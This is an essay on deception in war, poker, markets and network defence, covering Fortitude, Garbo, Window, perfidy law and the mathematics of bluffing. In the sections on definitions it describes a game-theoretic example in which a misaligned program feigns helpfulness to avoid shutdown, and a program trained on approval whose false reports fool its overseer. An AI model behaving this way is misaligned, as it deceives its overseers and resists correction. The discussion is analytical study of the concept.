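# Deception in war, poker, markets and computer networks, and what it suggests for artificial agents

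## What counts as deception

Deception means leading another party to a mistaken belief or a mistaken action. Soldiers, card players, traders and network defenders all practise it, and each field has developed its own theory and rules for it. More recently, computer scientists have begun to study it in artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective. The deceiver causes the mistake and the target makes it. Beyond that, definitions differ, most of all over cases like the following four.

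An army parks an inflatable tank at the edge of a wood. The enemy's photo interpreters count it as real and misjudge where the armour is. The army gains because the enemy wastes bombs on the decoy. The army has not said anything, true or false. The enemy never consented to the trick, though any competent staff expects decoys and probably has some of its own.

A poker player with a worthless hand makes a large bet on the last round. The opponent folds, and the bettor wins the pot. This is a bluff, a bet with a hand that the bettor expects to lose if the opponent calls. The opponent was wrong about the bettor's cards, or at least too unsure of them to call. A bet is not a statement, and both players knew beforehand that the game allows bluffing.

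A man sells a used car whose gearbox is about to fail. The buyer does not ask about the gearbox, the seller does not mention it, and the buyer pays the price of a sound car. The seller gains and the buyer loses, again without anyone saying anything false. It is unclear whether the buyer accepted the practice, because most buyers know that sellers keep quiet about faults, but few would say they had agreed to it.

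A company's security staff set up a honeypot, a server that does no real work but has made-up files and a login page with the name of a payroll system. An intruder spends a night copying the files while the staff watch. The intruder is wrong about what the machine is, the company gains, and this time every screen contains false statements. The intruder didn't agree to any of this, but he also didn't have permission to be there.

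### Lying, secrecy and error

Only the fake server comes close to being a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Rubber tanks, bets and silences are not statements. The server's payroll page might be a lie to a human intruder but not to an automated scanner, because under this definition nobody can lie to something they believe is a machine.

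Some lies don't deceive, and it is possible to deceive someone without lying. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but by bad luck it is true, so he has lied without deceiving them about where the man is. In the opposite case, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that the boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying. An attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds, but a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

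Whether the target accepts the practice matters mainly for deciding whether a statement is a lie. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that a liar must warrant, or in a sense guarantee, the truth of what he says. A negotiator who falsely says "That is the highest I can go" where people expect bluffing gives no such guarantee, so on Carson's view he isn't lying. He can still deceive a newcomer who believes him.

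Secrecy leaves the target ignorant, which is different from being mistaken, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The car seller is a borderline case. A buyer with no view about the gearbox would only be ignorant, but people who pay the price of a sound car generally assume that it is sound, and the seller's silence leaves that assumption in place. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, excerpted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when the uninformed person goes on to draw a false conclusion.

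People can form false beliefs without being deceived. A white object can look red in a certain light, and a friend can sincerely but wrongly report that there is no lecture on Friday. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) require any definition of deception to exclude such mistakes, and much of the dispute over intention is about how to meet that requirement.

### Showing the false and hiding the true

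The American strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley sorted deceptions by method into two kinds, each with three forms. The two kinds are simulation, which is showing something false, and dissimulation, which is hiding something true.

Dissimulation has three forms. Masking makes the real thing invisible, as a camouflage net does. Repackaging disguises it, as when a crew builds the outline of a lorry in canvas over a tank. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, defines these two similarly, drawing on a 1982 paper by Whaley. Dazzling leaves the thing in view but confuses the target about it, as when a dozen identical lorries drive past and one of them carries the headquarters. Simulation also has three forms. Mimicking copies the features of something real, and decoying draws attention to the wrong place. Pappa and Dirie (2025), who start their own design work from this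 scheme, describe the third, inventing, as showing the false by fabricating something.

Most deceptions combine simulation (showing something false) with dissimulation (hiding something true). A rubber tank works better as a decoy if a net covers the real one, and a bluffer hides a weak hand by betting as if it were strong. But dissimulation can also work alone. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an escort driver in Paris with three possible destinations, who takes a road that makes some progress towards all three. Even an observer who knows the map perfectly cannot tell where the car is going. The driver shows nothing false, so whether this is deception or good secrecy depends on the definition.

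### A coin in one of two hands

All of these methods depend on private information, something one party knows and the other does not, such as a card, a fault in a car or the date of an attack. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) compares work on deception in six fields, from military history to economics, and finds interaction, conflict, rationality and uncertainty in each. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose.

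Suppose one player hides a coin in the left or right hand and the other guesses which. A correct guess wins the coin, and a wrong one leaves it with the hider. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the hider uses the left hand 60% of the time, the guesser can name left every time and win 60% of the rounds. The guesser's choice stops mattering only if the hider uses each hand half the time, and the hider then keeps the coin in half the rounds. By the same reasoning, the guesser should name each hand half the time. Both players are then using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, because neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

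The stakes determine the probabilities. If a coin found in the right hand paid double, the hider would have to use the left hand two times in three. Guessing left would then win one coin with probability 2/3, and guessing right would win two coins with probability 1/3, so both guesses would win the same amount on average.

Suppose the hider can also talk. The guesser then faces the problem in a joke that Sigmund Freud reputedly loved. Pavel tells Trofim on a train that he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel really is going to Pinsk and only said so to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk. If the hider says "it's in the left" and such statements are usually true, the guesser will follow them. If they are usually false, the guesser will do the opposite. The hider therefore does best with words that have no connection to where the coin is. *A Causal Perspective on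 AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) cites a more general result of this kind. In two-player zero-sum games where a deceiver can distort a signal, the best distortion leaves the target with no information at all. A clever target in such a game ends up uncertain but need not believe anything false.

The buyer and seller of a car both gain if a sound car changes hands at a fair price, but they conflict over the price and over what the seller admits. In a mixed-motive situation like this, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, some statements are worth believing, which makes it possible for lies to succeed.

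### Four definitions

Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers have amended and widened this definition in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. One amendment adds keeping an existing false belief alive. Another requires that the deceiver work through evidence, so planting a belief by brain surgery does not count. Wider versions include making someone lose a true belief or preventing them from acquiring one. Still wider versions include allowing any of this to happen, and the widest include doing it unintentionally. The silent seller counts as a deceiver only under the versions that include allowing. Pawlick and colleagues adopted one of the wider versions for network defence because it covers the variety of tricks used there, although a philosopher may object that preventing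 a true belief only keeps someone ignorant.

This definition fits poker poorly, even in its broad forms. A bluff can succeed against an opponent who folds because he thinks the bettor has a strong hand about half the time, even if that estimate is exactly right.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, credit a second definition to Bond and Robinson (1988), in *The evolution of deception*: false communication that benefits the communicator. This definition doesn't depend on what the deceiver intends or what the target believes. The benefit has to come from the practice as a whole rather than from each act, or a bluff that the opponent calls would not be deceptive. The silent seller does not deceive under this definition, unless silence counts as communication.

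Bell and Whaley's own definition, which Liu and colleagues quote, is "the distortion of perceived reality". It is morally neutral and fits the rubber tank and the fake server very well, but it applies less clearly to the seller, who did not change what the buyer believed about the car.

Ward and colleagues avoid belief and perception altogether. They draw a game as a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which facts and decisions affect which others, and then ask three things about an equilibrium of that game:

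1. Would the target have acted differently if the deceiver had played some worse strategy, whatever best reply the target then made? If so, the deceiver has an incentive to influence the target.
2. Does this influence vanish in a changed model where the target can see the fact in question? If so, the influence ran through information about that fact.
3. Does the target in fact act differently from how it would act if it saw the fact?

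Three times yes means that the deceiver has an incentive to deceive the target about that fact.

Their main example has a program that is equally likely to be good (it shares a human's preferences) or bad (it does not). Only the program knows which it is. It earns 1 for acting according to its type, which means helping if it is good and refusing if it is bad, and loses 1 otherwise. It also earns 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human earns 1 for shutting down a bad program or leaving a good one running, and loses 1 otherwise. A bad program that refuses to help reveals its type and is shut down, so it scores 1 − 10 = −9. If it helps, it scores −1 + 10 = 9. Both types therefore always help, the human learns nothing from the help, and the program stays on. The human's average payoff is 0, but it would be 1 if the human could see the program's type.

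| Case | False belief caused on purpose | False communication that benefits the communicator | Distortion of perceived reality | Incentive to deceive, in the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy tank | Yes | Yes, if a dummy communicates | Yes | Yes |
| Bluff | Only if the opponent believes in a strong hand | Yes, if a bet communicates | Yes | Unclear |
| Silent seller | Only if omission counts | No, unless silence is a message | Doubtful | Yes |
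| Fake server | Yes, against a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program without evident beliefs, as target | No | Yes | Only if sensor data are perception | Yes, if it has an objective |
| Program without evident beliefs, as deceiver | No, if it has no intentions | Yes, if it can benefit | Yes | Yes, if it has an objective |

The bluff is unclear in the last column because a bet both suggests something about the cards and changes what the opponent must pay to stay in. An opponent who could see the cards would still respond to the bet, since without one there is nothing to call, so the answer to the second question is not a clear yes. Ward and colleagues concede that they cannot separate such combined influences without modelling beliefs. The coin game does not count as deception, but the reason is rather accidental. Every way of hiding is equally good against a guesser who picks at random, so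 there is no worse strategy to compare. The definition is also limited to incentives at an equilibrium, and many real targets are fooled because they have not yet worked out the equilibrium.

### Does deception require intention?

Two more of Ward and colleagues' examples show how broad their definition is. In one, a program reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. It is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gives coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand, and the operator has to guess. In the other, a program withholds an intelligence report it has not read from a commander who is deciding on a nuclear strike. This counts as deception when the report probably contains no warning of an attack. Many people would call the first program obscure and the second secretive, rather than deceptive. Ward and colleagues consider the breadth a strength because a guarantee against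 deception would rule out a great deal, but also a weakness because the definition groups together cases that differ in important ways. They suggest separating influence that serves the agent's aim from influence that is only a side effect.

This is roughly the argument for requiring intention. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional acts and "mislead" for the rest, so they would say the friend who was wrong about Friday's lecture misled people but didn't deceive them. Intention also distinguishes the acts we blame people for.

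Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that come. Artiga and Paternotte consider this plain deception by an animal that surely has no intentions. They argue that a definition of deception that doesn't require intention doesn't distinguish deception from error, while one that does require it excludes the firefly. One could answer, as the philosopher Birch does, that animal deception is a biological analogue of the human kind, much as an ant can be altruistic in its effects without concern for anyone. But an analogue is of little help with a program whose inner workings nobody can yet describe in terms of intentions.

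Biologists have mostly put costs and benefits where intention used to be. In the version of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a message *m* carries an amount of information about a state *q* equal to

$$I(m,q)=\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}.$$

If a photograph raises the probability of a tank at the edge of the wood from 0.2 to 0.8, it carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits in favour of a tank. If the tank is a rubber decoy, the photograph has made something false more probable, which Skyrms calls misinformation. Deception is then misinformation that systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay along similar lines, defends the requirement that the sender benefit, on the grounds that the aim is to explain signals that mislead systematically, not occasional errors.

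Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirements that deception benefit the deceiver and harm the target. People tell white lies that help the target, and in an experiment they cite, a fair number of participants told a lie that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else a lot. They admit that they found no real animal that deceives to its own detriment or for the target's good, and had to invent examples. But the human cases seem to be enough to drop both requirements from a definition. Ward and colleagues prove that truth is best for the target when the deceiver affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision. However, the proof assumes that knowing or not knowing the truth does not in itself benefit the target, so it does not cover white lies such as a husband's praise for an ugly dress.

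Artiga and Paternotte propose instead that something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping information from them, and succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists. A rubber tank gets its function from its designer's intention, and a firefly's flash gets its function from natural selection. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator does not deceive, since such calls exist because they usually warn of real predators.

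Training could take the place of selection in this account, which would then draw a distinction between programs that the causal definition does not. The program with the diamond gives unreadable coordinates because training rewarded accuracy, and it would still give them if no human could misread them, so it does not deceive. If the program were instead rewarded for a human's approval, and training kept its false reports because they fooled the human, those reports would be deceptive whether or not the program intended anything.

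## Deception in war up to 1945

The Chinese strategist Sun Tzu claimed some 2,500 years ago that all war rests on deception. In the Second World War, Britain made deception part of staff work, with permanent offices that reported to the chiefs of staff. In *Second World War Deception*, written for the US Air Force's staff college, Bacon (1998) examined six large Allied deception operations and judged that only one, Cockade, failed.

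### Notional armies and controlled agents

In 1940 Dudley Clarke, a British officer, set up a deception section in Cairo called 'A' Force. It specialised in notional units, which were divisions or armies that existed only in the reports reaching the enemy. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the Allies invented a Twelfth Army in the eastern Mediterranean, with twelve fictitious divisions, and made it appear to threaten Greece and the Balkans. To support the story, they recruited Greek interpreters and collected Greek maps and currency. In a supporting operation, Mincemeat, the British left a corpse in the sea off Spain with a briefcase of papers about a landing in Greece, and Spanish officials passed copies to the Germans.

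According to Bacon, Germany then raised its forces in the Balkans from 8 divisions to 18. Its high command also counted twice as many Allied divisions in the eastern Mediterranean as there were, and it kept using the inflated count for the rest of the war, which made later deceptions there easier. Clarke's maxim was that a deception has to make the enemy do something, not just believe something false.

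The London Controlling Section coordinated the deception plans. From July 1942 it worked closely with MI5, the security service, which controlled the German agents in Britain, and with MI6, the foreign intelligence service, which controlled the decrypted German messages known as Ultra. By the end of 1941 MI5 had identified every German agent in Britain, and those who would not change sides faced execution. Over the war, more than 120 agents of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, worked for MI5. This left the Germans with very few information channels, or separate sources for learning about Britain, that the British did not control.

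The most famous of these agents was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, British officials in Madrid and Lisbon turned him away three times in 1941. He then persuaded German intelligence to send him to London as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and used a guidebook to write reports as if he were in England. His controllers didn't seem troubled when he wrote that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". MI5 took him over in 1942. With his case officer, Tomás Harris, he invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each.

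At first, MI5 put most of its effort into making Garbo believable. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. His letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent". Another agent truthfully reported a warship on its way to Gibraltar, after the British had checked in Ultra that no submarine could intercept it. German spies in Spain later saw the ship arrive.

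In the coin game, the guesser has good reason to ignore anything the hider says, because their interests are opposed. The Germans listened to Garbo because they wrongly believed he was on their side, and most of their later mistakes depended on that belief.

### Why Cockade failed

Cockade also used double agents and false radio signals. General Frederick Morgan, who was planning the invasion of France, drafted it in June 1943. Coldspur's *The Demise of PROSPER* quotes his aim as "pinning the enemy in the West". It consisted of three sham invasions, all due that September: Starkey against Boulogne, Wadham against Brest and Tindall against Norway. The planners also hoped an invasion fleet would lure the Luftwaffe, the German air force, into a battle it would lose.

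The armed services were reluctant to commit forces to Starkey. The plan called for 2,300 American heavy-bomber sorties in 14 days. General Ira Eaker, whose Eighth Air Force had flown 5,356 combat sorties in the previous eight months, objected that he would have to abandon his bombing offensive. Headquarters cut the commitment to 300, but his crews eventually flew 1,841 bomber sorties. The planners also wanted two battleships in the fleet as "cheese in the mouse trap", but the Royal Navy refused to risk them. When 30 ships sailed towards Boulogne, neither the Luftwaffe nor the German navy responded.

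Wadham was a feigned landing by 13 divisions at Brest, which was beyond the range of Allied tactical aircraft. Most of the visible evidence for it was 75 dummy landing craft. An army staff branch had called it a "very weak plan" before it began.

Meanwhile, the Germans moved ten divisions out of northern France. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, their commander in the west, expected a landing at Boulogne and was angry to lose them, but his superiors correctly thought that the Allies would not invade western Europe in 1943. Cockade therefore had to replace a correct belief with a false one, and it could offer only a fleet without battleships and a landing without air cover. Germany kept its 12 divisions in Norway, but Tindall may have had little to do with it, because Hitler already considered Norway the "zone of destiny of this war". Cockade did clearly succeed in convincing the Germans that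 the Allies had 51 divisions in the British Isles, when they had 17, and this false belief became useful to the Allies a year later.

### Fortitude South, step by step

The historian Michael Howard, quoted in Liberation Trilogy's *A BODYGUARD OF LIES*, observed that after simulating a threat that did not exist, the planners had to hide a real one for 1944. The build-up in England was too large for them to conceal that an invasion was coming, but they could mislead the Germans about where and when. Fortitude South, the central part of a wider plan called Bodyguard, had two phases. Before the Normandy landing, it aimed to make the Germans expect the main attack in the Pas de Calais, several weeks later than the real one. Afterwards, it aimed to persuade them that Normandy was a diversion, so that they would keep waiting for the main attack.

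The Germans already expected, with good reason, that the Allies would land at Calais. HistoryNet lists some of its advantages: the shortest crossing, the most time for fighters over the beaches, flat country inland, a major port nearby at Antwerp and a direct route to the Ruhr. Germany's Fifteenth Army held that coast, while its Seventh Army held Normandy and Brittany. The deception only had to strengthen what the Germans already believed, an approach that American analysts later made into a rule called Magruder's principle.

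To make a second landing believable, the Allies needed a second army. David Strangeways, the head of deception on General Montgomery's staff, discarded an early draft of the plan and wrote a new one based on the First US Army Group (FUSAG), a headquarters that existed for administrative purposes and that the Germans had already discovered through radio intercepts. The planners placed it in Kent and Essex, opposite Calais, with 11 divisions and 150,000 simulated troops. They named George Patton as its commander because the Germans thought very highly of him.

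The Allies then supplied the evidence through several channels:

- Radio operators simulated the traffic of an army group on the move.
- Dummy landing craft of wood and canvas lay in the harbours and estuaries of south-east England, though they were so light that the wind overturned many of them.
- Allied aircraft flew more bombing and reconnaissance missions over the Pas de Calais than over Normandy.
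- Double agents reported small details, such as the badges on soldiers' uniforms, and left the Germans to work out which divisions were where.

The agents probably contributed most to the deception. Between January and the landing, Garbo and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages. Roger Hesketh, who served on the deception staff and wrote a history of Fortitude, found no evidence that false radio traffic or visual deception had contributed anything, and the Germans may not have been listening to the traffic. The air defences may have weakened the deception. According to Bacon, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel grew suspicious because German aircraft could easily photograph FUSAG's area but could hardly get near the rest of southern England. Even so, German intelligence counted 79 divisions in England in May 1944, when there were 52.

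The Allies learned from Ultra how far the Germans believed the story. On 1 June they read a report by Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, of a conversation with Hitler. Hitler expected diversions in several places, including Norway and Denmark, and then the main attack across the Strait of Dover.

Allied troops landed in Normandy on 6 June. Garbo had arranged to send a warning at three that morning, too late to be useful, but the German operator was not on the air. Garbo complained bitterly, and his standing rose. Google Arts & Culture's *Operation Bodyguard* reproduces a message of 7 June in which the German intelligence officer Karl Kühlenthal thanked him for leaving the command "completely forewarned and prepared".

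On 9 June Garbo reported that Patton's army group had not moved, and concluded that Normandy was a diversion to support a coming assault on the Pas de Calais. BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* describes a decrypted German message that passed his report to the high command, along with his claim that 75 divisions had been in England before the landing. The British therefore knew that the story had reached the high command.

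Hitler reversed an order in the same days, but accounts differ on the details. Bacon writes that Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army to Normandy on 9 June and cancelled the order on 11 June, after the Allies learned of it from Ultra and had a double agent report an imminent attack on Calais. Tidewater, in *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, a forum summary of an article by Craig Bickell, writes that Hitler released only the 1st SS Panzer Division, on 8 June. In this account, a different agent, Brutus, sent a warning that night, and Hitler withdrew the release on 10 June.

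| German force | Where it stayed | How long | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteenth Army | Pas de Calais | Until 25 July | Bacon |
| 2 armoured and 19 infantry divisions | Pas de Calais | Through July and August | MI5 |
| 1st SS Panzer Division | Near the Pas de Calais | Until 17 June; reached Normandy on 25 June | Tidewater |
| 116th Panzer Division | Near the Pas de Calais | Until 18 July | Tidewater |
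| 18 divisions, 12 of them in Norway | Scandinavia | During and just after the landing | Bacon |
| 22 divisions | Balkans | During the preparations for the landing | Bacon |

MI5's dates probably overstate how long the deception worked. According to Weapons and Warfare, British intelligence reported on 24 July that there had been "no considerable transfer" of troops from the Pas de Calais, but Bickell writes that by August the Germans no longer expected a second landing.

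Two other parts of Bodyguard were feigned threats to Norway and the Balkans. Bacon classes these as ambiguity deception, which adds credible alternatives to make the target less sure of the truth. Fortitude South was misdirection deception, which makes the target sure of one particular falsehood. Bacon concedes that partisans in Yugoslavia and Greece also helped keep German divisions in the Balkans.

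### How much did the deception achieve?

Howard called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation in the entire history of war". Mary Kathryn Barbier, in *D-Day deception* (2009), argues that other factors contributed as much or more, and that the Allies could have succeeded without it. HistoryNet finds her case convincing and gives two of her reasons. Allied bombing had damaged French transport so badly that the Fifteenth Army could hardly have reached Normandy in time, and the Germans had expected a landing at Calais from the start.

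The first phase of Fortitude looks less effective than its reputation suggests. In May 1944 Rommel moved the 21st Panzer Division to Caen, right behind the British beaches, and sent another division to the Cotentin peninsula, close to where the Americans would land. If Fortitude was meant to keep strong units away from Normandy, it failed with these two divisions.

For the second phase, the 1st SS Panzer Division gives a rough estimate of the delay. It reached Normandy on 25 June, eight days after its final release on 17 June. At the same pace, a division released on 8 June would have arrived around 16 June. So if an agent's message caused Hitler to change his mind, it delayed this division by about nine days. The eight days on the road support Barbier's point about transport, but bombed bridges do not explain why the 116th Panzer Division had no orders to move until 18 July.

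The Germans already believed the Allies would land at Calais, which explains the surprise on 6 June quite well. It explains less well why they were still waiting for a second invasion more than six weeks later, when a huge Allied army was already ashore in Normandy. To expect one, they had to believe that the Allies had enough divisions left in England to mount it, and the deceivers had been encouraging that belief since Cockade.

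Ward, in *D-Day bodyguard of deception was needed to protect the plan*, suggests that the deception's success owed as much to incompetent German intelligence as to Allied brilliance. Tidewater adds that German officers doubled their estimates of Allied strength because they expected a rival service to halve them before Hitler saw them. If so, FUSAG gave those officers the extra divisions they were already looking for.

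On the Eastern Front that summer, by contrast, the Soviet army mostly hid real forces. It simulated preparations for an offensive in the south, where most of its recent attacks had come, while massing 400,000 troops and 3,000 tanks in the centre. The German intelligence chief for the east, Reinhard Gehlen, had predicted a "calm summer" for the army group there. Bacon puts German losses in the offensive that followed at more than 350,000 men.

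### Metal strips and a feint at Berlin

The British also deceived German radar operators with Window, their code name for strips of foil-coated paper cut to match the radar's wavelength. A bundle dropped from a bomber spread into a cloud that returned echoes like those of aircraft. The History Man at Large's *Window and the RAF* (2011) says the system was ready by early 1942, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) did not use it until July 1943, over Hamburg.

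The debate in between lasted some sixteen months. The British feared that the Luftwaffe would copy the strips and use them against British radar. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans had considered the same idea and dropped it out of the same fear. The strips would work equally well against either side, so the decision depended on who stood to lose more once both were using them. The trials had already succeeded by then, but the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1945), a trade newsletter, put the delay at fifteen months and took it as a sign of technical difficulty.

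The War Cabinet approved the use of Window on 15 July 1943. Ten days later, according to History Learning Site, a radar station on the island of Heligoland picked up what looked like 11,000 bombers. The operators did not believe the number, and reported that something was producing large numbers of false echoes, among which they could hardly find the real aircraft. Window worked like the coin hider's random choice, because it left the Germans uncertain without making them believe anything false. RAF losses fell sharply for a short time, but the Germans reorganised their defences, and by early 1944 British losses were higher than ever.

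On 17 August 1943 the RAF combined the strips with a feint. It sent 596 heavy bombers (597 by another count) to Peenemünde on the Baltic, where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. Eight Mosquitoes, fast light bombers carrying Window, flew towards Berlin and drew German night fighters away from the real target. According to Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid*, this protected the first two waves of bombers but not the last. By then the Germans had worked out where the real attack was. The RAF lost 40 bombers, just under 7%, according to Cheshire Roll's *Peenemunde*, and 29 of them came from the two groups that the fighters caught in the final wave.

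The RAF also deceived its own crews. As the Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra* explains, the RAF told them that Peenemünde was developing a new radar that would threaten their aircraft. This gave them a reason to bomb accurately and prevented captured airmen from revealing how much the British knew about the rockets.

### Ruses and perfidy

International law permits most of this. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 allows "ruses of war". Article 23 forbids killing or wounding the enemy treacherously and making improper use of a flag of truce, the Red Cross emblem, or the enemy's flag, insignia and uniform. The Regulations do not define treachery.

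Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines perfidy as leading an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that confidence. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing anyone by perfidy. It permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

FUSAG's dummy landing craft were therefore permitted, as are the decoys that armies now use against drones. A soldier who raises a white flag and then shoots the men who come to accept his surrender commits perfidy. Garbo betrayed his controllers' confidence for years, but he never led them to think that the law protected them or him, so his reports were misinformation, which Article 37 permits. The size of a lie doesn't affect whether it is perfidy. False surrenders are forbidden because they make it dangerous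 to accept real ones, and soldiers on both sides need to be able to surrender.

Enemy uniforms fall in between. In December 1944 German commandos under Otto Skorzeny went behind American lines in American uniforms. A US military court acquitted him in 1947, and many lawyers took the verdict to mean that wearing the uniform was lawful as long as nobody fought in it. Article 39 of the Protocol is stricter, forbidding the use of enemy uniforms during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations.

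## The mathematics of bluffing, 1921 to 1950

Poker players expect bluffs, much as soldiers expect decoys. For a long time players treated bluffing as a matter of nerve and reading faces. Between 1921 and 1950, mathematicians worked out how to calculate which hands to bluff with, how often to bluff, and how much the bluffs earn on average.

The French mathematician Émile Borel published papers on the theory of games in 1921, 1924 and 1927. HET Website's *Émile Borel, 1871-1956* credits him with the abstract idea of a strategic game and the concept of a mixed strategy. The Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann proved that a best mixed strategy always exists, which Borel had not done, in a 1928 paper on parlour games, *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. According to Stanford University's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game*, he got the idea from poker, after noticing that a player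 who relies on probability theory alone will lose. The odds of holding the best hand don't tell a player how to respond to an opponent who is hiding his. In 1953 von Neumann and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet were still arguing over whether Borel had founded game theory.

### The minimax theorem

In the coin game, the hider can guarantee keeping the coin in half the rounds on average, and the guesser can prevent the hider from doing better. Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of strategies has a number like this, called the value of the game. Whatever the opponent does, one player has a mixed strategy that wins at least the value on average, and the other has one that loses no more than the value on average. The name "minimax" comes from the theorem's formal statement. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that the maximum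 of one player's minimum expected gain equals the minimum of the other's maximum expected loss.

A player with such a strategy can announce it beforehand and lose nothing. In poker, the opponent can know exactly how often the player bluffs, and only the cards need to stay secret.

The theorem guarantees that a best strategy exists but does not supply one. Poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, too many to work through at the time, so mathematicians solved small models of the game instead.

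### Von Neumann's poker

Von Neumann published his model in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Two players each put an ante of 1 into the pot. Each then receives a hand, a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The first player, the bettor, looks at his hand and either bets a fixed amount B or checks (declines to bet). After a check, the higher hand takes the pot of 2. After a bet, the second player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding B. If she calls, the higher hand takes everything. She cannot bet or raise.

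Von Neumann's derivation was long. He solved the game for finitely many hands, then let the number of hands grow without limit. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, use a shorter method. They find the hands at which a player does equally well with either of two actions. Suppose the bettor bets with hands below some number *a* and above some number *b*, and checks in between, while the caller calls with hands above *c*, which lies between *a* and *b*. It helps to treat the antes as belonging to neither player yet, so that folding earns 0.

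A caller whose hand is exactly *c* wins B + 2 by calling if the bettor's hand is below *a*, and loses B if it is above *b*. For calling to be worth the same as folding,

$$(B+2)\,a = B\,(1-b).$$

A bettor whose hand is exactly *a* can check and win the pot of 2 with probability *a*. If he bets, he wins 2 when the caller folds, which has probability *c*, and loses B when she calls. These are worth the same if

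$$2c - B(1-c) = 2a.$$

A bettor whose hand is exactly *b* earns 2*b* on average by checking. If he bets, he wins 2 against hands below *c*, wins B + 2 against hands between *c* and *b*, and loses B against hands above *b*:

$$2c + (B+2)(b-c) - B(1-b) = 2b, \quad\text{which reduces to}\quad 2b - c = 1.$$

In the last equation, *b* is halfway between *c* and 1 because a bet with a good hand pays only if the hand beats at least half of the hands that call.

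If the bet equals the pot, then B = 2 and the three equations become *b* = 1 − 2*a*, *a* = 2*c* − 1 and *c* = 2*b* − 1. Substituting the first into the third gives *c* = 1 − 4*a*, and substituting that into the second gives *a* = 1 − 8*a*. So *a* = 1/9, *b* = 7/9 and *c* = 5/9. The bettor bets with hands below 1/9 or above 7/9, and the caller calls with hands above 5/9.

The value of the game to the bettor is his average earnings over all his hands, minus his ante of 1. He earns 2/9 by bluffing with a hand *x* below 1/9, 2*x* by checking with a hand between 1/9 and 7/9, and 6*x* − 28/9 by betting with a hand above 7/9. These three ranges contribute 2/81, 48/81 and 40/81 to the average, which add up to 10/9. Subtracting the ante leaves 1/9. If neither player could bet, both would break even, so the right to bet is worth a ninth of an ante per round.

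For other bets the value is B/((B + 1)(B + 4)). The value is highest when B = 2, a bet the size of the pot. Betting half or twice that amount earns the bettor 1/10.

### One bet in three

The bettor bluffs with the weakest 1/9 of his hands and also bets the strongest 2/9, so one third of his bets are bluffs. A caller's hand between 1/9 and 7/9 beats every bluff and loses to every other bet. Calling with it risks 2 to win 4 and earns, on average, 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0, the same as folding, so the caller can't improve her result by calling more or less often with these hands.

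In this model, the right share of bluffs among a player's bets rises with the size of the bet, B. It is B/(2B + 2), which is a quarter if the bet is half the pot and close to a half if the bet is very large. The formula in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same share for a game in which some cards lie face up. If a player has the winning hand with probability 1/4, given the visible cards, and the bet equals the pot, he should bluff one time in six when he doesn't have it. He then bluffs in 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8 of all rounds, half as often as he holds the winning hand.

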